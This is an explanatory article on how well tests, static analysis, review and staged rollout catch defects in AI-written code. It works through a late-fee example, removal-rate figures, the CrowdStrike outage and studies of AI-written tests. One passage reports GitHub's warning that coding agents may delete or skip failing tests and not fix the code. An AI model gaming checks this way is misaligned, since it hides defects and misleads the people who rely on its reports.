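# Testing and Automated Quality Assurance for AI-Written Software, and Their Limits

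## What is being checked, and why does AI-written code raise the question?

Software quality assurance is the work of finding mistakes in a program before its users do. Engineers run the program on chosen inputs, use tools that search the code for known kinds of mistakes, and read one another's changes. These practices are much older than AI-written code, and most of them take no account of who wrote the code. Since about 2025, AI models have written a large share of the new code at some companies, and they now also do a growing share of the checking. People disagree about how well the older checks work on AI-written code, and about how much to trust a model's check of code that it or a closely related model wrote.

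### One function and one defect

Suppose a company wants its billing program to charge a $5 fee on any invoice still unpaid "after 30 days". That phrase is a *specification*, a statement of what the program is supposed to do. Specifications range from one-line requests like this one to long formal texts. Someone, or some model, then writes this function:

```python
def late_fee(days_unpaid):
    if days_unpaid >= 30:
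        return 5
    return 0
```

The company meant to give customers thirty full days to pay and to charge the fee from day 31. But `>=` means "at least", so the function charges on day 30 too. The wrong sign is a *defect*, a mistake in the code, whether or not it has caused trouble yet. A *failure* is wrong behaviour of the running program. This defect causes a failure on only one input, 30 days, for which the function returns 5 although the customer owes no fee. It correctly returns 0 for 29 days and 5 for 31 or 400 days.

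A *test* runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. If an engineer tests 10 days and 45 days, the program returns 0 and 5, and both tests pass. Only a test at 30 days exposes the defect. The source of the right answer is called the *test oracle*. Here it might be the written specification, the customer contract, or a clerk who has sent these invoices for years.

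Oracles can be wrong too. Many people would read "after 30 days" as "once the thirtieth day arrives". A tester who reads it that way expects 5 for the input 30, gets 5, and misses the defect.

The *generator* is the AI model that writes the code. A *checker* is whatever judges the code, whether a set of tests, an analysis tool, an AI reviewer, a proof checker or a person. An *escaped defect* is a defect that passes every check and reaches users.

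### What a coding agent does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's internal use of its Claude models has changed. From 2023, engineers asked chatbots for short snippets and copied the output into their own files. By 2025, *coding agents*, which are language models connected to tools, could write and edit whole files. Agents can now run the code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

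Given the late-fee request, an agent would typically search the repository (the project's files and their history) for the billing code, open the files that look relevant and add or change the function. It would then run the project's tests, read any error messages and edit again until the tests pass. Finally, it would submit a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code base that is checked before anyone merges it. A fixed series of automatic checks, called a development pipeline, usually runs at that point.

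So by the time an outside checker receives the code, the agent has often used some of the tests as feedback for its own edits, and it may have had permission to change them. GitHub, which hosts software repositories, tells reviewers in its guide to AI-generated code to watch for tests that the agent deleted or skipped instead of fixing the problem. It also warns of calls to functions that do not exist, invented software packages, and code that "looks right" but does not match the intent. `late_fee` is an example of the last problem. It is short and tidy, and nothing about it looks odd. GitHub advises running the tests and static analysis tools (programs that inspect code for likely defects) first, and then asking whether the code solves the right problem.

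### Misses and false alarms

A checker can make two kinds of error. It can fail to report a real defect (a *miss*) or report one that doesn't exist (a *false alarm*). *Recall* is the share of real defects that the checker reports, and *precision* is the share of its reports that identify real defects. If a code base holds 20 defects and a reviewer files 15 reports, 12 of them correct, the reviewer has missed eight defects and raised three false alarms. Recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and precision is 12 out of 15, or 80%.

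The two pull against each other, because a reviewer that reports every faint suspicion will find more defects and waste more of people's time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how they struck the balance for the AI reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They want each reported finding to be worth more than it costs. If $p$ is the chance that a finding is right, their measure of its value comes to

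$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

Here $S$ is the loss avoided by fixing a real defect, $V$ is the effort of having a person look into the finding, and $F$ is the damage a false alarm does. In an invented example, a real defect takes up an hour if it gets through, checking a report takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes through distraction and lost trust. A report with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 48 − 5 − 2 = 41 minutes. One with a 10% chance is worth 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, so the reviewer should withhold it. The break-even point is about 21%. It would be far lower for a defect in a payment system that could lead to weeks of lost time.

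OpenAI accepted lower recall for higher precision, reasoning that engineers will bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. But it favored recall in the automatic checks it uses while training code-writing models, where false alarms don't bother anyone.

Precision is also much easier to measure than recall, because someone can go through the reports and decide which are real. Measuring recall requires a count of all the defects, including those nobody has found, so in practice researchers either plant defects themselves or count against a list of known ones. The accuracy of the recall figure then depends on that list.

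### How much code models write

The best-known figures come from the companies that sell the models. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next ‘26* in April that 75% of all new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at 25%. At Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of the merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in preview in February 2025.

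In October 2026, Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, and that the filing put Claude's share of contributions to the company's code base in September at more than 90%. In Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, Pichai calls the 75% figure "like meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch.

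All of these figures are self-reported by companies with a product to sell, and they measure different things. Anthropic's 80% is a share of lines merged to production. Its leaders had earlier estimated 90% or more, but that estimate included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic regards the lower figure as conservative because its method fails to attribute some lines to Claude. The September figure is a share of "contributions", which could mean lines, single edits or whole sets of changes. The filing does not define the word, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. Part of the rise from 80% to 90% may therefore reflect a change in what was counted. Anthropic concedes in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

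Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. News articles later credited him with saying that this had come true at Anthropic, but an outside researcher argued in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that it had not. In January 2026, a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI wrote 70% to 90% of Anthropic's code.

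The share of code written by AI is lower outside the leading laboratories. Fortune cites a study in the journal *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of recent American functions on GitHub in Python, a common programming language. Microsoft put its own share at about 30% in April 2025. In a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025, on average. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which reports the survey, notes that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured. Despite this uncertainty, the share is rising, and even the lowest of these figures is large enough to make the quality of the checks matter.

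The other problem is volume. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. But quantity matters for checking, because someone or something has to go through all of the code. Anthropic now calls human code review a new bottleneck. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI start from the same observation, and by October 2025 their AI reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Both companies have a model review code before a person reads it.

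### Two claims

Two separate claims stand behind the reliance on automatic checks, and people who accept one need not accept the other.

**The first claim is that ordinary quality assurance can filter out most defects in AI-written software.** Ordinary quality assurance means the tests, analysis tools and pre-merge review that companies already apply to human work. The argument for the claim is that a test comparing `late_fee(30)` with the correct answer fails whether a person or a model chose the wrong sign. Tests also take little effort to run, and an agent can run them after every edit.

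Early results from inside the companies also look good. Pichai reported that in the first four weeks after Google's engineers received Argon, the company's newest Gemini model, they submitted 30% more code changes, while rollbacks (reversals of changes that turned out badly) fell by a third. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have stopped roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its public website.

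Neither result strongly supports the claim. Four weeks is a short time for defects to appear, and Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* cautions that the figures do not establish how much of the improvement is due to AI. In Anthropic's result, catching a third of the defects is respectable because they had already escaped the checks in use at the time, but the other two thirds would have escaped again. The result also appears to concern mainly code that people wrote, since Anthropic presents the bugs as mistakes that its engineers missed.

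Checks could also continue to filter out most defects, as the claim says, while users encounter several times as many. If a team's code contains 100 new defects a month and its checks remove 90, 10 get through. If the team then merges eight times as much code with the same density of defects, checks that still remove 90% let through 80 a month. To get back to 10, they would have to remove 98.75% of all defects.

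**The second, stronger claim is that a checker can catch errors the generator cannot detect.** It concerns *blind spots*, the kinds of defect that a system tends both to make and to miss when it checks. The best argument for it is that showing code is wrong is easier than writing it correctly. The generator has to make `late_fee` work for every input, whereas a checker only has to find one input on which it fails.

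Trębacz and colleagues found some support for this. Their reviewer recovered a large share of the serious issues on a human-confirmed list, even when limited to a small fraction of the computation the generator had used. On pull requests written entirely by Codex, 46% of the reviewer's comments led to a code change, compared with 53% on human-written ones. They conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on the model's own work.

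In that study, however, the generator and the reviewer are the same underlying model. The reviewer found fewer of the known issues in Codex's code than in human code, and its performance on Codex's code dropped faster as computation was reduced. The list of known issues came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments, which people then verified, so it omits any defect that both generations of reviewer miss. The 46% figure also excludes defects the reviewer misses, because it covers only what happens after the reviewer comments.

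Whether a second review catches an error depends partly on why the generator made it. If the generator took "after 30 days" to mean "from day 31" but produced the wrong sign, a second review, even by the same model, has a fair chance of finding the mismatch. If it took the phrase to mean "from day 30", the same model may well repeat that reading as reviewer and find that the code matches it. More computation would not obviously help, because the function is correct under that reading. Information the generator did not have would help, for example from the contract, the clerk, or a reader who interprets the phrase differently. Experiments are needed to establish whether a second model would be such a reader.

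## How does a development pipeline filter out defects?

Each stage of a development pipeline removes some of the defects that reach it and lets the rest through. The number that remain at the end depends on how good each stage is at catching defects and on whether the stages miss the same defects.

### One change, stage by stage

Suppose the agent submits `late_fee` with the wrong comparison sign. In many projects, a *compiler* first translates the code into instructions the machine can run and rejects text that breaks the rules of the language. A *type checker*, often part of the compiler, verifies that each operation receives the right kind of value. For example, it rejects code that passes the word "thirty" to a function that needs a number. Both are good at catching calls to functions that don't exist, a typical mistake of AI models. Standard Python checks neither types nor whether functions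 exist before running the code, so Python projects need a separate tool for this. Neither a compiler nor a type checker will catch the mistake in `late_fee`, because `>=` and `>` are both legal ways to compare two numbers.

*Static analysis* searches the code, without running it, for patterns that often go with defects, such as an unused variable or a database connection that the program never closes. In a study from about 2005, Wagner, Jürjens and colleagues (2017, *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests*) ran three such tools on five Java systems, four of them from the telecommunications company O2 Germany. On average, two thirds of the warnings were false. In one system, a tool falsely warned 46 times that the program had left a database connection open. The tools could not detect logical errors, such as a wrong result, because no general pattern marks them; a tool cannot work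 out from the text of `late_fee`, for example, when the fee is due.

*Unit tests* run one function at a time. They can expose the defect in `late_fee` if someone tests day 30 and expects 0, but they don't check how functions work together. Suppose `late_fee` takes the number of days since the company sent the invoice, but the calling code counts from the day the service ended. Both pass their own tests, yet together they charge people too early. *Integration tests* run several components together to find such mismatches. *End-to-end tests* operate the whole system as a user would, for example by creating an invoice, moving the clock forward 31 days and looking at the bill. These tests are slow, so teams write fewer of them. The tests also seldom reproduce the load of real use. The several hundred test cases in the O2 study missed unclosed connections that cause trouble only when many people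 use the system at once.

In *review*, a person or a model reads the change. A reviewer can notice that the code ignores a case or solves the wrong problem without guessing the input that would reveal it. When three developers reviewed one of the O2 systems, they found every type of defect the tools had found and 17 other types, including wrong results. They were less thorough on simple patterns, spotting one unused variable where the tools found seven. A reviewer will also approve `late_fee` if they interpret "after 30 days" the same way the generator did.

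After the merge, the company gives the new version to a small share of users (the *canary* group) and then to larger groups, a process called *staged rollout*. *Monitoring* counts crashes, error messages and slow responses, and a *rollback* restores the old version if the counts look bad. These measures can catch failures that nobody imagined beforehand, but only if the failures produce a signal. A $5 charge that looks normal but is wrong crashes nothing, so the company would probably learn of it from a customer's complaint. Because such defects may not trigger a rollback, the drop in rollbacks that Google reported for its newest model is weak evidence of fewer defects.

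### What the stages remove together

Let $r_i$ be the share of defects reaching stage $i$ that the stage removes. This *removal rate* equals the stage's recall if someone correctly fixes every real defect it reports. If $D$ defects enter a pipeline of $n$ stages, the number remaining is

$$D \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - r_i)$$

If a hypothetical pipeline receives 1,000 defects and static analysis removes 30% of them, 700 remain. Unit tests remove 50% of those and leave 350, integration tests remove 40% and leave 210, and review removes 50% and leaves 105. Together, the four filters remove almost 90% of the defects, though none removes more than half of those it receives. This is the main attraction of a pipeline. The order of the filters doesn't change how many defects remain, but it does affect the time and effort required, so it makes sense to run the quick automatic checks before asking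 a person to read anything.

The calculation assumes that a defect that three stages have missed is as easy for the fourth to find as any other. But suppose no stage can detect 80 of the 1,000 defects, perhaps because everyone misread the same sentence of the specification. The four stages then catch all but about 97 of the other 920, so about 177 defects remain in total.

A fifth stage of the same kind, removing half of the defects it can detect, would cut the original 105 to about 53. In the pipeline with invisible defects, it would cut 177 only to 128, and adding more stages of these kinds would never bring that number below 80.

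The invisible defects also distort the measured removal rates. The review stage now receives 273 defects and removes 97, a rate of 35%, although reviewers still catch half of the visible defects. A company that measured its reviewers on a fresh sample of visible defects would therefore overestimate their removal rate at the end of the pipeline. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Software Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, warns that analyses often ignore such dependence between techniques. His own model multiplies the chances of a miss separately for each defect, so it still counts a defect that every technique is certain to miss among those that remain. When one AI model checks another's code, the number of such defects depends on how often both models miss the same ones.

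### Measured removal rates

The most widely quoted figures for real projects come from the consultant Capers Jones, who began this work at IBM in the 1970s. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, counts the defects a team finds before release and those customers report in the 90 days after it. If the team found 90 and the customers 10, the removal rate is 90%. He puts the American average for the whole process at about 85%, and says that the best projects reach 99% by combining formal inspections, static analysis and tests. (An inspection is a review with assigned roles and separate preparation.)

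Wagner's survey, which covered 68 papers, offers a broader comparison, though not a fully independent one, because it includes some of Jones's earlier figures.

| Kind of check | Jones, average (range) | Wagner, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Automated unit tests 40% (20–50%); system tests 42% (27–55%) | 50% (7–89%) |
| Review | Informal 50% (35–60%); formal code inspection 85% (60–96%) | 34% (8.5–93%) |
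| Static analysis | 85% (65–95%) | One study: 81% of known defects, 22% of the severest |

The two sources roughly agree on tests, but the ranges are so wide that an average is a poor guide to any one team. The share of defects that static analysis finds depends on what counts as a defect. In the O2 study, the single study in the bottom row, the tools found most of the defects because 613 of the 769 on the combined list only made the code harder to read or change. Of the 37 that could crash the application, the tools found 8, reviews 13 and tests 16. Tests and tools found no defects in common, which supports using both. But the study counted only defects that at least one technique had found, so its totals omit any that all three missed.

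Other measurements also make 85% look far too high for defects that cause failures. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) presents a collection of real bugs that each sit in a single statement. SpotBugs, a popular analysis tool for Java, located about 12% of them on a setting that also produced more than 200 million warnings. The paper also cites a study in which three tools located 4.5% of bugs. These figures may understate what the tools can do, because they exclude any bug that a developer's own analysis tool caught before the code was saved.

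Jones's numbers are also doubtful for more general reasons. DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)* shows that his presentations from 2000 to 2013 used the same table of "U.S. averages" with no values changed. It also questions what counts as a defect, and whether a typing mistake that a programmer corrects three seconds later should. Shape of Code's *Applied Software Measurement* argues that Jones calculated many of the tables in his best-known book from lines of code and rules of thumb. The 90-day window can also miss defects that are reported later. DevelopSense describes a company that tracked escaped defects for six months, but its customers typically took eighteen months or more to install an update fully, so most of the bug reports arrived after the counting had stopped.

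Jones's worked example contains an arithmetic error. The example starts with 5,000 defects, applies four kinds of test and assumes that 7% of repairs introduce a new defect. Jones subtracts these new defects from the remainder instead of adding them, and so gets 613 delivered defects. If a share $b$ of repairs introduces a new defect, each factor in the product should be $1 - r_i(1 - b)$, which gives about 835.

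His better pipeline, which starts with fewer defects and puts formal inspections before the tests, delivers 76 defects by his count and about 91 after the same correction. Much of that advantage depends on the assumption that inspections remove 85% of defects. If they removed 34%, the mean in Wagner's survey, about 340 defects would remain. It's reasonable to conclude that single stages often miss half or more of the defects and that combinations of stages do much better, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

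### Rates for AI-written code

Comparable stage-by-stage rates for AI-written code do not seem to exist. The large comparisons of human and AI code mostly don't measure what share of defects each stage removes. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) detects defects only with static analysis tools, and *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) does the same in three programming languages. These papers can compare how many warnings each kind of code triggers, but they can't show what share of defects static analysis removes, because they don't count defects that the tools miss. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review, describes other studies that run the code against test suites. Those studies can't show what share of defects the tests catch, because they don't count defects that the tests miss.

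*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) looks more directly at the process, using a full record of how Claude wrote a 21,000-line Python tool and a test suite of similar size, with no human-written code. Of 105 occasions on which the model generated code, 14.3% contained a real error that the model's own tests caught before the code was saved to the project's history. On 3.8% of the occasions, the production code itself was wrong. So tests written by a model do catch some of that model's errors. But Leith had no count of the errors the tests missed, so the share of errors they removed can't be calculated from his figures. He also knows of no comparable figure for human programmers.

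The removal rates for human code may not apply to AI-written code either. If models make fewer errors that a compiler can catch but more often misread the request in plausible ways, the early stages will have fewer defects to remove and review will have to catch more of them. An estimate can also count one filter twice. If an agent has already edited its code until the unit tests pass, running those same tests again in the pipeline has a removal rate close to zero.

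### The CrowdStrike outage

In the outage of July 19, 2024, several stages missed the same defect in software that people wrote. CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, whose *sensor* runs on each protected computer. Part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows and loads early in startup, so a crash there brings down the whole machine. The company updates the sensor by releasing new versions of its code and by sending out small files of detection rules, which leave the code unchanged. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, new code went through several kinds of automated test and then a staged rollout, beginning with the company's own machines. A program called the Content Validator checked the rule files before release.

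CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the defect to a sensor version from February of that year. A definition file let rules of a new type examine 21 input values, but the sensor code supplied only 20. All 12 automated test cases had a *wildcard*, which accepts any value, in the 21st position, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. The first rules the company sent to customers also had a wildcard there, and they worked.

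On July 19 CrowdStrike released a rule with a real condition in the 21st position. The validator, like the definition file, was written for 21 values, so it approved the rule. On customers' machines, the sensor then tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

The validator, the rule and the definition file were consistent with one another, but all three were based on the wrong number of values from the running code. More validators built on the same definition would also have approved the rule. A different kind of check would have caught the mismatch easily. Within days CrowdStrike had added one that compares the number of values when it builds the software, and another that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It also wrote tests that put a real condition in every position.

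TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems restarted repeatedly. CrowdStrike withdrew the file, but some machines kept crashing before they could receive the correction, according to its notice, reposted as *revised statement on falcon content* (2024). Those machines needed a separate workaround. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by July 24 and about 99% by July 29.

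CrowdStrike had not released the rule file in stages. A sensor with the new file crashed at the next Windows event of the relevant type, so a canary group would very probably have revealed the problem. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that failed, roughly 80,000 would have crashed before anyone could stop the release, which would still have been a serious incident. The company now sends each new rule file to a canary group and then to larger and larger groups, waiting at each step.

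### What rollout and rollback can limit

A test or a review has to identify a problem before the code is released. A company can roll back a release without knowing which line is at fault, as long as it sees a sign of trouble and has an older version that works. Staged rollout can therefore limit the harm from the 80 invisible defects in the hypothetical pipeline, although all 80 stay in the code until someone diagnoses them.

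The harm from a defect grows with the number of people exposed and the time until the company reacts. If a faulty version reaches 1% of users for one hour, it does about 1/2,400 of the harm it would do by reaching everyone for a day, assuming harm builds up at a steady rate.

A canary release limits the damage only if the failure shows up in the canary group. Suppose a defect causes a crash in one request out of 10,000. If the group makes 5,000 requests, the chance that it sees no crash is $0.9999^{5000}$, or about 61%. With 50,000 requests, the chance falls below 1%. Waiting longer helps because the group makes more requests, but a company that merges many changes a day will be reluctant to wait long for each. Some failures also appear only after a certain number of days. A two-day trial of `late_fee` on new invoices could not reveal what happens on day 30.

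Rollback also restores only the program. The company can refund a wrong $5 fee, and people could repair the crashed Windows machines, at great expense. But restoring the old version of a program won't bring back customer records that the new version deleted without a backup, or make leaked medical files private again. A staged rollout reduces the number of people affected, but it doesn't protect those in the first group. Before running a script that deletes old records, a team would do better to try it on a copy of the data. This test finds only the mistakes that someone thinks to look for in the result.

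## What does a passed test show?

A passed test shows that, on one input, the program's output matched the answer written in the test. It gives no direct evidence about any other input, and it means little if the written answer is wrong. Engineers have good tools for choosing more and better inputs, but much less help getting the answers right. In a large recent experiment on AI-written code, test suites that encountered a defect usually failed to report it.

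### Where the right answers come from

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys test oracles, which are ways of deciding whether a program's output is correct. It reports that researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically but had paid far less attention to oracles. An ideal oracle would always give the right answer, but nobody has one except for the most trivial programs, so testers use substitutes.

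A formal specification is one substitute, though few teams write one. Another is the previous version of the program. In *regression testing*, engineers check that a change hasn't broken what already worked, assuming the old behavior was right. This is useful if an agent tidies up the billing code and no fee is supposed to change. It doesn't help when `late_fee` is new, and if the old version already charged on day 30 by mistake, a corrected version will fail the regression test. A third substitute is a second, independently written version of the program. If the two versions disagree, at least one is wrong.

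Where none of these exists, a person has to judge the outputs, but that is not always possible. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker described "non-testable programs", such as those people write because nobody knows the answer in advance.

### Full coverage with the defect still there

*Coverage* is the share of the code that runs when the tests run. Statement coverage counts statements, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so an `if` needs one test where the condition is true and one where it is false. Here are the two tests of `late_fee` from the beginning, written as code. Each `assert` reports an error if its comparison is false.

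```python
assert late_fee(10) == 0
assert late_fee(45) == 5
```

The test at day 45 makes the condition `days_unpaid >= 30` true, so the function runs `return 5`. The test at day 10 makes it false, so the function runs `return 0`. Together, the tests run every statement and take both branches, so statement and branch coverage are both 100%, but the function still charges customers a day early.

Coverage would also stay at 100% if someone deleted the `== 0` and `== 5` and only called the function, because it measures which code ran, not whether a test checked the result. Low coverage is more informative, because tests can't reveal anything about a line they never run.

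### Planting small defects

*Mutation testing* measures whether the tests would notice a mistake. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests *kill* a mutant if at least one of them has a different outcome on the mutant than on the original. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants killed, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original. Five mutants of `late_fee` might look like this:

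| Change | Day 10 | Day 45 | Day 30 | Killed by the two tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0 | 5 | 5 | |
| `>=` becomes `<` | 5 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | 0 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 1 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| `>=` becomes `>` | 0 | 5 | 0 | No |
| `30` becomes `31` | 0 | 5 | 0 | No |

The mutation score is three out of five, or 60%, and both survivors point to day 30. This is a real improvement on coverage, which gave no hint that anything was missing. (Both survivors also happen to be the correct program, since they charge from day 31.)

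The tester now adds a test for day 30 and needs an expected answer. If she takes it from the customer contract, she writes 0, the test fails and she has found the defect. If she instead runs the function and records its output, 5, the mutation score rises to 100%. The defect is then harder to remove, because anyone who corrects the sign will get a failing test. A model that writes tests by reading the code can easily do the same.

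### Generating thousands of inputs

In *property-based testing*, the tester writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs and looks for one that breaks it. For `late_fee`, she might require that the fee is always 0 or 5 and that it never falls as the days increase. The faulty function satisfies both rules. To catch the defect, she would need a rule such as "no fee for 30 days or fewer", which again depends on reading "after 30 days" correctly.

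The tool also has to try the right number. If it draws at random from 0 to 365 days, it has a 24% chance of trying day 30 in 100 draws and about a 94% chance in 1,000. So the technique largely solves the problem of choosing inputs for a function this small, provided somebody has written the right rule.

Some rules relate several runs of a program to each other, so the tester doesn't need exact answers. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes $e^x$. A tester may not know $e^{0.3}$, but she knows that $e^{0.3} \times e^{-0.3}$ must equal 1. Such *metamorphic relations* work outside mathematics too. A search for pages with either of two words should return at least as many results as a search for one of them. But these relations are only partial oracles, since a program that computes $2^x$ by mistake also passes the $e^x$ check.

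*Fuzzing* runs a program on huge numbers of random or deliberately malformed inputs and checks for crashes and similar failures. Barr and colleagues call a crash an implicit oracle, because it can be recognized without a specification or any knowledge of the program's purpose. A fuzzer can therefore run unattended. It would soon find that `late_fee("thirty")` stops with an error, but it would never flag a $5 charge on day 30. Fuzzing is much better suited to defects like the one behind the CrowdStrike outage. A fuzzer that put random conditions in all 21 fields of the rule file would probably have crashed a test machine before the file crashed any customer's machine.

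### How much a long run of passes can prove

Suppose the oracle is perfect and a company tests its program on $n$ inputs drawn at random from real use, with no failures. If the true chance of failure on each input is $p$, a clean result has probability

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If each test independently fails with probability $p$, the probability that all $n$ tests pass is $(1-p)^n$. This equals 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the failure rate were any higher, all $n$ tests would pass less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore use $3/n$ as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

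After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one failure per 1,000 inputs. A company that sends a million invoices a month could still make 1,000 wrong charges monthly within that bound. Even so, 3,000 random invoices would test `late_fee` much better than the two picked by hand. If one invoice in 500 reaches the function on day 30, the sample is over 99% likely to include at least one such invoice, and a clerk checking its fee against the contract would then find the defect.

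For programs that must almost never fail, the same formula gives impractical amounts of testing. To show a failure rate below one per billion hours, a company would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is roughly 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines in parallel.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA for systems such as aircraft controls. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Just waiting for such a system to fail once would take ten billion hours on average.

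They also examined whether engineers could shorten testing by fixing defects as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 defects to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second, because the remaining defects cause failures less and less often.

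Testing takes less time for systems that rarely receive input. If a program receives one input a day in real use and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of about 1.3 years for the same target. For one input a month, the expected time is 16 days. They add that somebody must decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

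*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, by Littlewood, similarly concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Still, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical systems, while recognizing that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

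Most business software doesn't need such extreme reliability, but two conditions of the $3/n$ bound are hard for any team to meet. The tests must be a random sample of real use, which hand-picked cases like days 10 and 45 are not. The program must also stay the same, because an edit can introduce a new defect, so strictly speaking each change resets $n$ to zero. That is pessimistic when the change is small and far from the code in question, but a team that merges AI-written changes all day will seldom keep one version unchanged long enough to collect much evidence about it.

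### Coverage and mutation on AI-written code

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) measured how well coverage and mutation scores work when models write both the code and the tests. The study used five small or older models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models wrote 233,300 Python programs for tasks from four public benchmarks, half from the original task descriptions and half from versions that researchers had deliberately made defective, for example by leaving out information.

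The researchers compared the programs with reference solutions and found that 73,785 were faulty. They discarded every program whose fault at least a quarter of the tests could trigger, then kept the hardest remaining one for each task and model, which left 6,066. A model then wrote a pool of tests. The researchers built a suite by picking tests from this pool at random and keeping those that raised the coverage or mutation score, until the suite scored as high as the whole pool. They repeated this 100 times for each program and measure.

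They distinguish between *triggering* a defect, which means running an input on which the output is wrong, and *detecting* it, which also requires the test to hold an answer that the wrong output fails to match. A test of `late_fee` on day 30 always triggers the defect, and detects it only if the expected answer is 0. The averages across models and benchmarks were:

| Suites chosen to maximize | Defects triggered | Defects detected |
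|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | 1.8% |

The suites missed about two thirds of the defects because they never ran an input that would reveal them. Of the defects they did trigger, they detected only about one in twenty. Running the whole pool of tests would have helped little, since it detected between 3% and 8% depending on the benchmark. Branch coverage did best on average, although the paper's abstract describes mutation testing as marginally better than the coverage measures. The best measure varies by benchmark, so on this evidence it matters little which of the three a team uses.

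The researchers selected these defects for being hard to trigger, so the results do not show that tests find only 1% or 2% of the defects in AI-written code. In the full set, half of the faulty programs failed roughly a third or more of the tests, and about 16% failed nearly all of them. The sample is also unusual because the task descriptions were deliberately defective, although vague requests are fairly common in practice.

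Hamidi and colleagues then tried to improve the tests' expected results. They took the inputs that had triggered a defect and asked a model to work out the expected result from the task description, without showing it the faulty code. For suites selected by mutation score, this raised detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average, to between 8% and 9%. The largest gain was on GPT-5-mini's programs for one benchmark, where detection rose from 1% to 28.6%. The original suites had triggered 77% of the defects in those programs, so the model still got many expected results wrong even when it had a revealing input and the task description.

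For the suites selected by coverage, detection did not change. The researchers attribute this to the procedure, which replaces only the expected answers and leaves the inputs alone. But the same was true of the mutation suites, where detection improved. Until someone repeats the experiment, the 6.6 points are a rough indication at best. The researchers conclude that people must still check the expected answers. That seems likely, but the study had no human testers to compare with the models.

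### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. A model receives an issue and the project's code and submits a patch. An automated grader counts the issue as solved if the patch passes a set of tests. AI companies have often quoted their models' scores on the benchmark. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a study of whether the projects would accept the patches.

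METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what a project merges, from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each one. The AI patches came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the previously merged human patches.

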